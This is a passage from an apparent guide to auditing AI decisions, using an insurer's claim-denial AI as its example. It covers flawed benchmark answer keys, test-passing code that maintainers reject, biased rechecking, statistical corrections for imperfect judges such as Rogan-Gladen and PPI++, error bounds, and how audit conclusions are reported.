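Scoring one episode twice would have revealed the fault with almost no extra work. The insurer can avoid the fault by scoring a copy of the claims database. But some systems don't allow such tests. On a second benchmark, Chen couldn't run the controls because he couldn't construct the correct final state from outside. Before buying a claims system, an insurer should ask whether the system will let it load and score a prepared final state.

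### Mistakes in the answer key

None of these controls shows whether the reference solution is right. If the insurer's expected result wrongly denies a practice claim, an AI step that also denies it will pass.

Coding benchmarks show how many such mistakes can survive careful preparation. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from the history of open-source software. An AI system reads the description of a problem and writes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark then runs tests that the system hasn't seen. The benchmark's makers chose the problems from 1,699 candidates after three experts had reviewed each one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5 to 10 per cent of the 500 were flawed.

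OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). This means at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems are seriously flawed.

Some tests required details that were not in the description. In one problem, the tests called a new function by a particular name, so a correct patch that named it differently would fail. Other tests covered additional work. In one case, they checked fixes for three faults when the description mentioned only one.

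OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of all tasks), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

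*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the whole set, gives a lower figure of 15 to 24 per cent. It counts tasks that can't be solved because the description is ambiguous or the tests are too narrow. OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lenient that an incomplete patch could pass. Lenient tests were the main problem in 4.1 per cent of tasks according to the researchers and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures drop to about 23 and 25 per cent, so much of the disagreement may be about what "broken" means.

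Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 per cent of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes. A model may also have seen the solution in training, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. An insurer should therefore investigate surprising passes on its practice claims as well as surprising failures.

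FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors too, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. In May 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* shows that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original set.

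*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that all models scored higher after the correction but ranked in a similar order. So a faulty key can still rank systems fairly well, though the τ-bench case shows that it doesn't always do so. Such a key might be good enough for an insurer that only has to choose between two versions of its AI step, but the insurer can't use it to decide whether the error rate is below 4 per cent. To find mistakes in its own key, the insurer should have a second handler decide a random sample of the practice claims without seeing the key.

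### Code that passes the tests but would not be accepted

An oracle can also apply its rules perfectly but cover too little. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compares SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of software maintainers. Maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests (PRs), to merge into a project.

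Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they weren't told which patches came from people. These 47 served as known-answer controls, but the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. Maintainers may often reject sound patches, or their standards may have changed since the projects accepted these 47.

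METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of 68 per cent. If maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate was 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 points below the test pass rates, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even allowing for inconsistency in their judgements.

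Only some of these are false passes. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. They rejected others for failing to solve the problem or for damaging other code, and passing those was a mistake under either definition of correctness.

The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which a human programmer would normally do, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR therefore claims only that the test scores overstate how useful the models are without further work, not that the models can't write acceptable patches.

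METR found little sign of the opposite mistake, where tests reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only 1 of those problems. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because an over-strict test wrongly rejects a patch only when the patch is otherwise good, and 27 problems are too few to rule out a rate as high as 19 per cent.

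These tests resemble a claims program that checks whether the AI step closed the claim, sent a letter and quoted a real clause. That program would pass the suitcase denial. The insurer can find out how much the program misses by having handlers review a sample of the denials it passes, mixed with some denials already known to be correct.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Once the insurer suspects its reference labels contain mistakes, the easiest remedy is to re-examine the cases where the AI step and the label disagree. This can only raise the AI step's score, as was the case when the senior colleague re-read only the 130 disputed denials. How far the score then exceeds the true accuracy depends on how many cases both the AI step and the label got wrong.

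Suppose an AI step makes 1,000 decisions, each either "approve" or "deny". It gets 900 right, and 50 of the reference labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, 10 per cent of the label errors, or 5, fall on the AI step's 100 mistakes. In those 5 cases, the AI step and the label agree on the wrong answer, because there are only two options. The other 45 label errors fall on correct decisions and cause disagreements.

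Now suppose instead that half of the label errors, 25, fall on the AI step's mistakes, perhaps because both followed the same misreading of the policy:

| | Independent errors | Half the label errors fall on the AI step's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI step right, label right (agree) | 855 | 875 |
| AI step right, label wrong (disagree) | 45 | 25 |
| AI step wrong, label right (disagree) | 95 | 75 |
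| AI step wrong, label wrong (agree) | 5 | 25 |
| Measured accuracy before rechecking | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Measured accuracy after rechecking | 90.5% | 92.5% |

A perfect recheck of the disagreements corrects every label in the second row, so all 900 correct decisions now count as correct. It never touches the fourth row, where the wrong decisions still count as correct too. With C correct decisions and B cases in which both are wrong, the measured accuracy among N decisions is

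(C + B) / N.

That gives (900 + 5) / 1,000, or 90.5 per cent, if the errors are independent, and (900 + 25) / 1,000, or 92.5 per cent, if half of the label errors coincide with the AI step's. The true accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases. In the right-hand column, the original figure was correct because the label errors that lowered the AI step's score cancelled those that raised it. The recheck removed only the errors that lowered it.

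Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) describes it as accepting the result when a new test agrees with an imperfect reference, and using a third test to resolve disagreements. The third test can also be wrong, which the example above leaves out.

Amazon used disagreements in this way to improve the labels for its research reports. When an AI fact-checker disagreed with a label, it had to give evidence and reasons, and an auditor compared these with the reasons for the original label. After four rounds, accuracy on the claims with known answers had risen from 60.8 to 90.9 per cent. Those hidden answers make the result convincing, because without them Amazon could not have ruled out that the labels had only moved closer to the AI's opinions. Amazon also reports that its fact-checker scored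 83.4 per cent on the finished benchmark, against 69.1 per cent for an earlier system, but part of that lead may come from labels that the fact-checker's own objections helped to shape.

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements too. The right-hand column has 900 of them. Suppose the insurer rechecks 200 at random and finds 6 in which the AI step and the label were both wrong. That is 3 per cent, or about 27 of the 900. Subtracting 27 from the 925 decisions counted as correct leaves 898, an accuracy of 89.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 87 to 91 per cent.

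The insurer must weight the rechecked cases when it combines them. It rechecked all 100 disagreements but only 200 of the 900 agreements, so each sampled agreement stands for 4.5 cases. Without weighting, the estimated accuracy of the AI step would be only 73 per cent, because it was right in 25 of the disagreements and 194 of the sampled agreements, or 219 of the 300 rechecked cases.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) measured this mistake in simulations of programs that identify patients from electronic health records (EHR). Reviewers checked every patient the program flagged but only some of the others. Across 162 scenarios, ignoring this difference understated the program's accuracy by about 22 percentage points and overstated by 13 points the share of true cases it found. Adjusting for the known chance of review removed nearly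 all the bias. The adjustment worked less well when the chance of review also depended on the patient's true condition. The insurer might have a similar problem if handlers could swap awkward files for easier ones.

Agreement on a small sample can make an oracle seem more reliable than it is. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model rechecked 40 verdicts and agreed with all of them. According to the paper, the two models could share mistakes, and the recheck did not test the scorer's rejections. Even a perfect reviewer could not have concluded much from 40 cases. If the true error rate were 7 per cent, the chance of finding no errors would still be about 5 per cent (0.93⁴⁰). The study needed to exclude error rates of around half a per cent, which would require a reviewer to check about 600 cases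 without finding a mistake.

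## Calculating what oracle errors do to the result

Testing the oracle gives the insurer an estimate of how often the oracle passes wrong decisions and how often it fails correct ones. The insurer can use these two rates to work out how far the reported accuracy is likely to be from the true accuracy, and sometimes to recover the true figure.

### From true accuracy to measured pass rate

Let a be the share of the AI step's denials that are correct, q₁ the chance that the oracle passes a correct denial, and q₀ the chance that it fails a wrong one. The false fail rate is then 1 − q₁, and the false pass rate is 1 − q₀. The oracle's passes consist of correct denials that it rightly passes and wrong denials that it misses, so the measured pass rate is

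p = q₁a + (1 − q₀)(1 − a).

Suppose a model judge has a q₁ of 0.95 and a q₀ of 0.80. If 900 of 1,000 denials are correct, it passes 855 of them, plus 20 of the 100 wrong ones. The insurer therefore measures an accuracy of 87.5 per cent when the true accuracy is 90 per cent. If the true accuracy is 95 per cent, the insurer measures 91.25 per cent.

Both results are too low because most of the denials are correct, so the judge wrongly fails more denials than it wrongly passes. It would overstate the accuracy of a poor AI step, measuring 65 per cent for one that is right 60 per cent of the time. The measured and true figures are equal only when the true accuracy a is (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₁ − q₀), which for this judge is 80 per cent.

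An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this bias. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.7 assessing 1,000 cases. Over 10,000 repetitions, the usual 95 per cent interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy levels. Judging more cases narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias.

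The formula also shows what happens to comparisons. If two versions of the AI step have accuracies a and b, and the judge has the same error rates on both, the measured difference is

(q₁ + q₀ − 1) × (a − b).

The factor q₁ + q₀ − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect oracle and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the decision was correct, such as an oracle that passes everything. Here it is 0.75, so the true difference of 5 points between 95 and 90 per cent is measured as 3.75 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the insurer would need about 430 denials from each version with perfect labels, but about 1,060 with this judge's verdicts.

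### Working back to the true accuracy

Solving the formula for a gives

a = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge above, a measured 87.5 per cent becomes (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 90 per cent.

The insurer has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration sample, a set of cases that both the oracle and a better one have labelled. Suppose the judge assesses all 1,000 denials from one month, and a senior handler labels a random 200 of them. The handler marks 180 as correct and 20 as wrong. The judge passes 171 of the 180 and fails 16 of the 20, which gives the rates of 0.95 and 0.80. It also passes 700 of the other 800 denials, or 87.5 per cent.

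The estimate of q₀ comes from only 20 denials. If the judge had caught 12 of them instead of 16, the corrected accuracy would be 86 per cent instead of 90. But the result is far more sensitive to q₁, because most of the denials are correct. Lowering q₁ by 2 points raises the corrected accuracy by about 2.5 points, while lowering q₀ by 2 points reduces it by less than 0.3. An insurer with a fairly accurate AI step should therefore take particular care to estimate the false fail rate well, even if it worries more about false passes.

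Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + a² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)².

n is the number of cases that only the judge assessed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct decisions in the calibration sample. The first term comes from the judge's pass rate and the other two from the estimates of q₀ and q₁. If the judge is weak, the denominator is small, which makes all three terms larger. The calculations here leave out Lee and colleagues' minor adjustments for small samples.

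With n = 800, m₀ = 20 and m₁ = 180, the 95 per cent interval is 90 per cent plus or minus 5.4 percentage points. If the insurer treated q₁ and q₀ as known exactly, it would report a margin of only 3.1 points. If it used only the handler's 200 labels, the margin would be 4.2 points. The insurer would therefore get a more precise answer by leaving out the judge's 800 verdicts than by adding and correcting them.

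Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the human labels alone. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited and q₁ equals q₀, both rates have to exceed about 85 per cent when half of the decisions are correct, and about 93 per cent when 90 per cent are correct. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, though the strongest came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

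### A judge that correction cannot rescue

The customer-service study in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* contains a judge for which the correction is useless. That judge failed about 3 per cent of correct episodes and passed about 92 per cent of wrong ones. By arithmetic, q₁ is therefore about 0.97 and q₀ about 0.08, and the factor, calculated before rounding, is only about 0.04. The same arithmetic for the other evaluators gives:

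| Evaluator | q₁ | q₀ | Factor | Measured size of a true 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.4 points |
| Same judge with the policy | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 4.6 points |
| One-bit rule | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 4.7 points |
| Final-state scoring | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 6.4 points |

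Dividing by 0.04 multiplies any change in the raw pass rate by more than 20. In the weighted sample of labelled episodes, the judge's pass rate was 94.9 per cent, which the formula corrects to 56.8 per cent, the share that people had judged correct. Across all 2,160 episodes, the judge passed 95.6 per cent, which the same formula corrects to about 72 per cent. A difference of 0.7 points in the raw pass rate therefore changes the corrected accuracy by more than 15 points.

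The factor is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.04 to 0.13 if we treat the 120 labelled episodes as a simple random sample. That interval includes zero, where the pass rate would contain no information about accuracy, and negative values, where a higher pass rate would mean lower accuracy. The stronger judge in the third row makes many mistakes, but they are balanced enough that its verdicts are still informative.

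### Corrected rates below zero

The correction can also fail with an accurate oracle. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested four language models by asking them to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and measured how often they named something that wasn't in the catalogue. The oracle was Claude Sonnet 4.6, also one of the four models tested. It compared each recommended title with eight similar catalogue entries. Ravikumar measured the oracle's errors using human labels for 201 titles.

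The models seldom invented films. The oracle flagged between 0.6 and 2.7 per cent of film titles as missing from the catalogue, depending on the model. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, three of the four rates were below zero.

Ravikumar attributes this to the small number of labels, since only 3 of the labelled film titles were missing from the catalogue. But the published error figures imply that the oracle made just one mistake on films, rejecting one of 40 genuine titles, a false fail rate of 2.5 per cent. That is higher than the measured rate for three of the models. For the model with a measured rate of 0.6 per cent, the corrected rate is (0.6 − 2.5) / 0.975, or about −1.9 per cent. Separately, 3 missing titles are too few to show how reliably the oracle catches them. It caught all 3, but an oracle that catches only 37 per cent of missing titles would still catch all 3 one time in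 twenty.

For toys, where about half of the recommendations were missing from the catalogue, the correction gave possible rates and widened the range across the four models from 49.3–61.0 per cent to 44.4–65.4 per cent. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

A negative rate shows only that the measured rate is no higher than the oracle's false fails alone could produce. Rounding it up to zero would suggest that the models invented no films, which the data don't establish. An insurer with a very accurate AI step has the same problem. If 1 per cent of its denials are wrong and the judge fails 5 per cent of the correct ones, the insurer will measure an error rate of nearly 6 per cent, and about six in seven of the judge's fails will be mistaken.

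A related formula in medical research, which corrects the measured accuracy of a new test for errors in the reference test, behaves similarly. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, report that this formula can give impossible results when fewer than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of patients have the disease. In one simulation where 1 per cent of patients had the disease, the average estimated detection rate was above five trillion, although a detection rate can't exceed 1. This happened because the formula divides by an estimate of the number of sick patients, which was sometimes almost zero.

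### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same two sets of cases in a simpler way. The insurer takes the judge's pass rate on the large sample and corrects it by the judge's average error on the small, well-labelled one:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the 800 + (handler's pass rate on the 200 − judge's pass rate on the 200).

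The judge passed 175 of the 200 labelled denials (171 correct and 4 wrong), and the handler passed 180. The judge was therefore 2.5 points too strict, and the estimate is 87.5 + 2.5, or 90 per cent. The insurer doesn't need to estimate q₁ and q₀ separately or divide by a factor that might be close to zero.

A refined version, known as PPI++, decides how much attention to pay to the judge:

estimate = handler's pass rate on the 200 + λ × (judge's pass rate on the 800 − judge's pass rate on the 200).

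Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 uses the handler's labels alone. Suppose the judge had passed only 85.5 per cent of the 800, 2 points below its pass rate on the 200 denials that the handler read. Those 200 would then probably be a slightly lucky draw, with fewer mistakes than usual. The best λ for this judge is about 0.5, so the insurer would lower its estimate by half of the gap, from 90 to 89 per cent. If the judge were worthless, the best λ would be 0 and the estimate would stay at 90 per cent.

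For the insurer's original figures, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Handler's 200 labels alone | 90% | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 90% | ±5.4 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 90% | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 90% | ±3.3 points |

The last three rows are in the expected order. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, provided the labelled cases are a random sample and both samples are large. With pass-or-fail verdicts, no method of this general kind is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

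They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes each, and two model judges. They used a random tenth of the votes as the calibration sample and repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90 per cent intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for the basic method and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. An interval 96 points wide barely narrows down a win rate that must lie between 0 and 100 per cent. The judges' factors were low, between 0.14 and 0.46, which hurts Rogan-Gladen most. Uncorrected verdicts were worse still, because for some combinations their intervals never contained the true win rate.

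All these methods adjust the judge's results to match the handler's decisions. If the handler wrongly confirms a fifth of the bad denials, the corrected figure will be a good estimate of the share of denials the handler would confirm, but it will still be too high or too low as a measure of accuracy.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

In the table, PPI++ gives the same margin as about 318 handler labels would give alone, so the judge has saved the insurer from collecting about 118 more labels. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 200 handler labels would give the same margin as 200 / (1 − ρ²) labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the handler's. Here ρ² is 0.46, so the limit is about 372 labels.

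Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were smaller than this limit.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the formula above shows where such a limit comes from when the labels are correct and randomly sampled, the judge's verdicts are free, and the judge is more likely to pass a correct decision than a wrong one. Suppose the AI step and the judge are each right on 900 of 1,000 denials. The most useful judge with that accuracy catches all 100 wrong denials and wrongly fails 100 correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each handler label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. In general, the maximum is 2a, which never exceeds 2.

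Most judges with that accuracy would save less. A judge that passes every denial is also right on 900 of the 1,000, but its verdicts never vary, so it saves nothing. The insurer therefore can't work out how many expert labels it can do without from a 90 per cent agreement rate alone, and should calculate ρ from the calibration sample.

The limit matters most for new systems, which may be better than any available judge. An insurer can avoid it by giving the judge something the AI step lacks, such as access to the airline's baggage records. The judge may then be more accurate than the AI step even if the judge's underlying model is not.

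### Error rates from another time or another system

Because expert labels are expensive, the insurer will want to reuse them. Rogan-Gladen handles this better than prediction-powered inference if the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect decisions stay the same but the share of correct decisions changes. Suppose the AI step's accuracy falls from 90 per cent in April to 80 per cent in July, and the insurer still uses April's calibration sample. The judge passes 80 per cent of July's denials. Rogan-Gladen correctly estimates accuracy at 80 per cent. Prediction-powered inference adds the 2.5 points by which the judge was too strict in April, and estimates 82.5 per cent.

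A calibration sample with extra wrong denials causes a larger error. If the insurer builds one from 100 correct and 100 wrong denials, the judge passes 115 when it should pass 100, so it appears 7.5 points too lenient. Subtracting those 7.5 points from the original 87.5 per cent gives 80 per cent instead of 90. The insurer can avoid this by weighting the labelled cases according to their chance of selection, if it knows those chances. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When 50 per cent of the test cases and anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent of the calibration cases were correct, only Rogan-Gladen, of the methods they compared, remained unbiased.

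That result holds only if q₁ and q₀ stay the same, and they may change if the insurer changes the AI step. Suppose the old and new versions are each right on 90 per cent of denials, but the judge catches 80 per cent of the old version's mistakes and only 50 per cent of the new one's. The judge passes 90.5 per cent of the new version's denials. With the old error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an accuracy of 94 per cent, so the insurer will believe that the new version is 4 percentage points better.

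*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how serious oracle errors can be. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a public benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
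| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration sample for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a separate sample for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate sample for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's factor was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing the uncorrected gap of −12.7 by Qwen's 0.38 gives about −33, which suggests the shared error rates came from Qwen's answers. The correction more than doubled a gap that already had the wrong sign. PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval missed the true value.

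Fiedler recommends reporting q₁, q₀ and the factor for each system, along with a confidence interval for the difference between the factors. If this interval excludes zero, the systems should not share a calibration sample. But sharing can still be unsafe if the interval includes zero. In mathematics, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. Yet in the Rogan-Gladen estimate with shared error rates, Gemma was 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

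Measuring the rates on the AI step's own denials also accounts for mistakes that the AI step and the judge share. Each shared mistake in the calibration sample counts as a wrong denial that the judge passed, which lowers q₀. Error rates measured on planted mistakes, or on another system's decisions, leave out this overlap. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared two medical corrections that take the reference test's error rates as given, and both failed when the reference test's errors were clearly correlated with those of the test being evaluated.

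The rates can change even if the insurer doesn't change the AI step or the judge. Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of wrong baggage denials but only 50 per cent of wrong medical ones. If three quarters of the wrong denials concern baggage, q₀ is 0.80. In the skiing season, when perhaps half of them are medical, q₀ falls to 0.70. If the insurer has enough labels for each type of claim, it can estimate accuracy separately for each type and then combine the results in proportion to the number of claims. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that includes the judge's error rates, and one version allows those rates to differ between groups of outputs.

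### When the oracle finds no errors

When the oracle passes every case in the sample, the corrections above help little, because the usual margin of error is calculated from p(1 − p)/n, which is zero when p is 1. The insurer can still put an upper limit on the error rate.

Suppose the oracle is perfect and a share w of the denials is wrong. The chance of finding no wrong denials in n random ones is (1 − w)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of w at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small w, it is approximately

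w = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. With no errors in 300 denials, the upper limit is 1 per cent. If the oracle finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent.

An oracle that misses errors weakens the conclusion. If it catches a share q₀ of wrong denials, the chance that a random denial is both wrong and caught is q₀w. The rule of three limits this product, so the limit on w itself is 3 / (n × q₀):

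| Share of wrong denials that the oracle catches | Upper limit on the error rate after 300 passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 8%, like the small judge in the customer-service study | 13% |

With an oracle that catches 60 per cent of errors, the insurer would need 500 passes in a row, instead of 300, to lower the limit to 1 per cent.

The 60 per cent is usually an estimate too. If it comes from a test in which the oracle caught 30 of 50 wrong denials, the true share could be as low as about 48 per cent. The limit after 300 passes would then be about 2.1 per cent. Because this figure combines two 95 per cent limits, the insurer can be only 90 per cent confident in it.

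A long run of passes may also mean that the oracle has stopped working. A judge that fails 5 per cent of correct denials should fail about 15 in a sample of 300 even if the AI step made no mistakes. The chance that it fails none is about one in five million. An insurer that sees 300 passes from such a judge should rerun its known-answer controls before it calculates a limit.

The rule also assumes that the 300 denials are separate random cases. If the insurer tests 30 claims ten times each, the AI step will probably get the same claims right or wrong each time. If the repetitions always agree, the insurer has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent.

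## What an audit can claim

The best estimate was that 90 per cent of the denials made by the travel insurer's AI step were correct, give or take 3.3 percentage points. The auditor has to report such a result in a way the board can rely on, and can claim only as much as the oracle supports.

The table lists the possible conclusions from weakest to strongest, using figures from earlier examples.

| Conclusion | What the auditor might write | Oracle evidence it needs |
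|---|---|---|
| No conclusion | "We cannot say how often the denials were wrong." | None beyond the AI step's own reports, or an oracle that failed its known-answer controls |
| Agreement with a named oracle | "The model judge passed 87.5 per cent of the 1,000 denials." | An oracle that passed its controls, with its version and its definition of correctness on record |
| A range for accuracy | "Between 2 and 92 per cent of the denials were correct." | Trustworthy verdicts on some cases, and a count of the cases without one |
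| Accuracy corrected for measured oracle error | "About 90 per cent were correct, with a 95 per cent interval from 86.7 to 93.3." | A random calibration sample from the same system and period, labelled by a better oracle |
| Fitness for a stated use | "This version meets the board's limit of 15 per cent wrong denials, until its next update or the skiing season." | A range or corrected figure whose worse end meets a limit set in advance, from an oracle that nobody used to tune the system |

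Judging more denials with the same oracle doesn't move a result to a stronger row. The range of 2 to 92 per cent from the appeals may be too wide to use, but it does describe how many denials were correct.

For the last row, the auditor compares the limit with the upper end of the interval. Up to 13.3 per cent of the denials may be wrong, which is within a limit of 15 per cent. If the limit were 12 per cent, the auditor could not conclude that the AI step meets it, even though the best estimate is 10 per cent.

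Richard and colleagues say such a conclusion rests on an assurance case, which consists of claims about what must hold, evidence bearing on those claims, and an argument that evidence from the test applies to the system in use. They consider the argument the weak part for agentic systems, because these systems can change after the test. They conclude that the documented testing methods may support narrow claims but can't support broad ones about a whole system. They also conclude that someone should take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and set conditions under which the evidence expires. For the insurer, the skiing season is such a condition, because it changes the mix of insurance claims.

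### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors have long had to write about incomplete evidence. International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out when they should depart from a clean opinion on a company's accounts. The opinion they give instead depends on whether they found errors or couldn't get enough evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive, which roughly means it affects the accounts as a whole.

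| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has enough evidence and found misstatements | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts "except for" a stated matter. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why.

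Suppose the insurer has lost the files for 100 of the 1,000 denials, all of them medical. An auditor could report on the other 900 and state explicitly that the report excludes those 100 medical denials. If the insurer can't produce a complete list of its denials, the auditor should disclaim an opinion, because any sample might leave out the worst cases. If a sound review found that the AI step was wrong in 40 per cent of its denials, an adverse opinion would be appropriate. A board should not read a disclaimer as a mild adverse opinion, or as a sign that the auditor found nothing wrong.

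Under the standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also cannot give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. An auditor of AI decisions could follow the same rule, since readers would remember the favourable sentence about baggage claims and forget the disclaimer. If managers withhold evidence, the financial auditor must ask them to stop. If they refuse, the auditor must tell the people who oversee them and try to get the evidence another way. If that fails and the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the auditor must resign from the audit where the law allows it, or disclaim an opinion.

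A financial auditor decides whether accounts contain material errors and doesn't normally estimate an error rate. The insurer's board needs that rate, so its auditor should report the rate as well as an opinion.

### Two measures of veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays compensation for injuries and illnesses connected with military service. In December 2021 it introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for relevant facts, writes a summary and orders a medical examination if the evidence looks insufficient. VA says a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

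In April 2026 Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, told Congress that accuracy had reached 93.95 per cent, the highest 12-month rate in two years. She credited AI-assisted tools, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. In November, Hogan (2026) presented an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*. According to the text on KSL, VA counted more than 66,000 evidence-gathering errors in fiscal 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026.

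The two measures differ in nearly every respect:

| | Issue-based accuracy | Evidence-gathering errors |
|---|---|---|
| What VA counts | Medical conditions decided without an error that affects, or could affect, the veteran's benefits | Failures in VA's legal duty to help veterans obtain evidence |
| Denominator | All conditions in the sampled claims | None |
| How cases enter | Monthly random samples of completed claims, both approvals and denials | A veteran contests a decision |
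| Who judges | VA's quality reviewers, with a checklist | More senior VA staff, who read the existing file again |

Both figures can be right. VA completed 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal 2025. If each claim had contained just two conditions and VA had decided 6 per cent of those conditions wrongly, it would have made 360,000 errors that year.

The rate also depends on the unit, as it did with the insurer's refused items and denied claims. VA measures accuracy both by issue and by claim, and a single mistake makes the whole claim count as wrong, according to *The STAR Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected Claims-Processing Deficiencies* (2020), a report by VA's inspector general. GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 2014 that VA had reported 96 per cent accuracy by issue and 90 per cent by claim for fiscal 2013. At today's 94 per cent, a claim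 with five conditions would be entirely correct only 73 per cent of the time if errors were independent.

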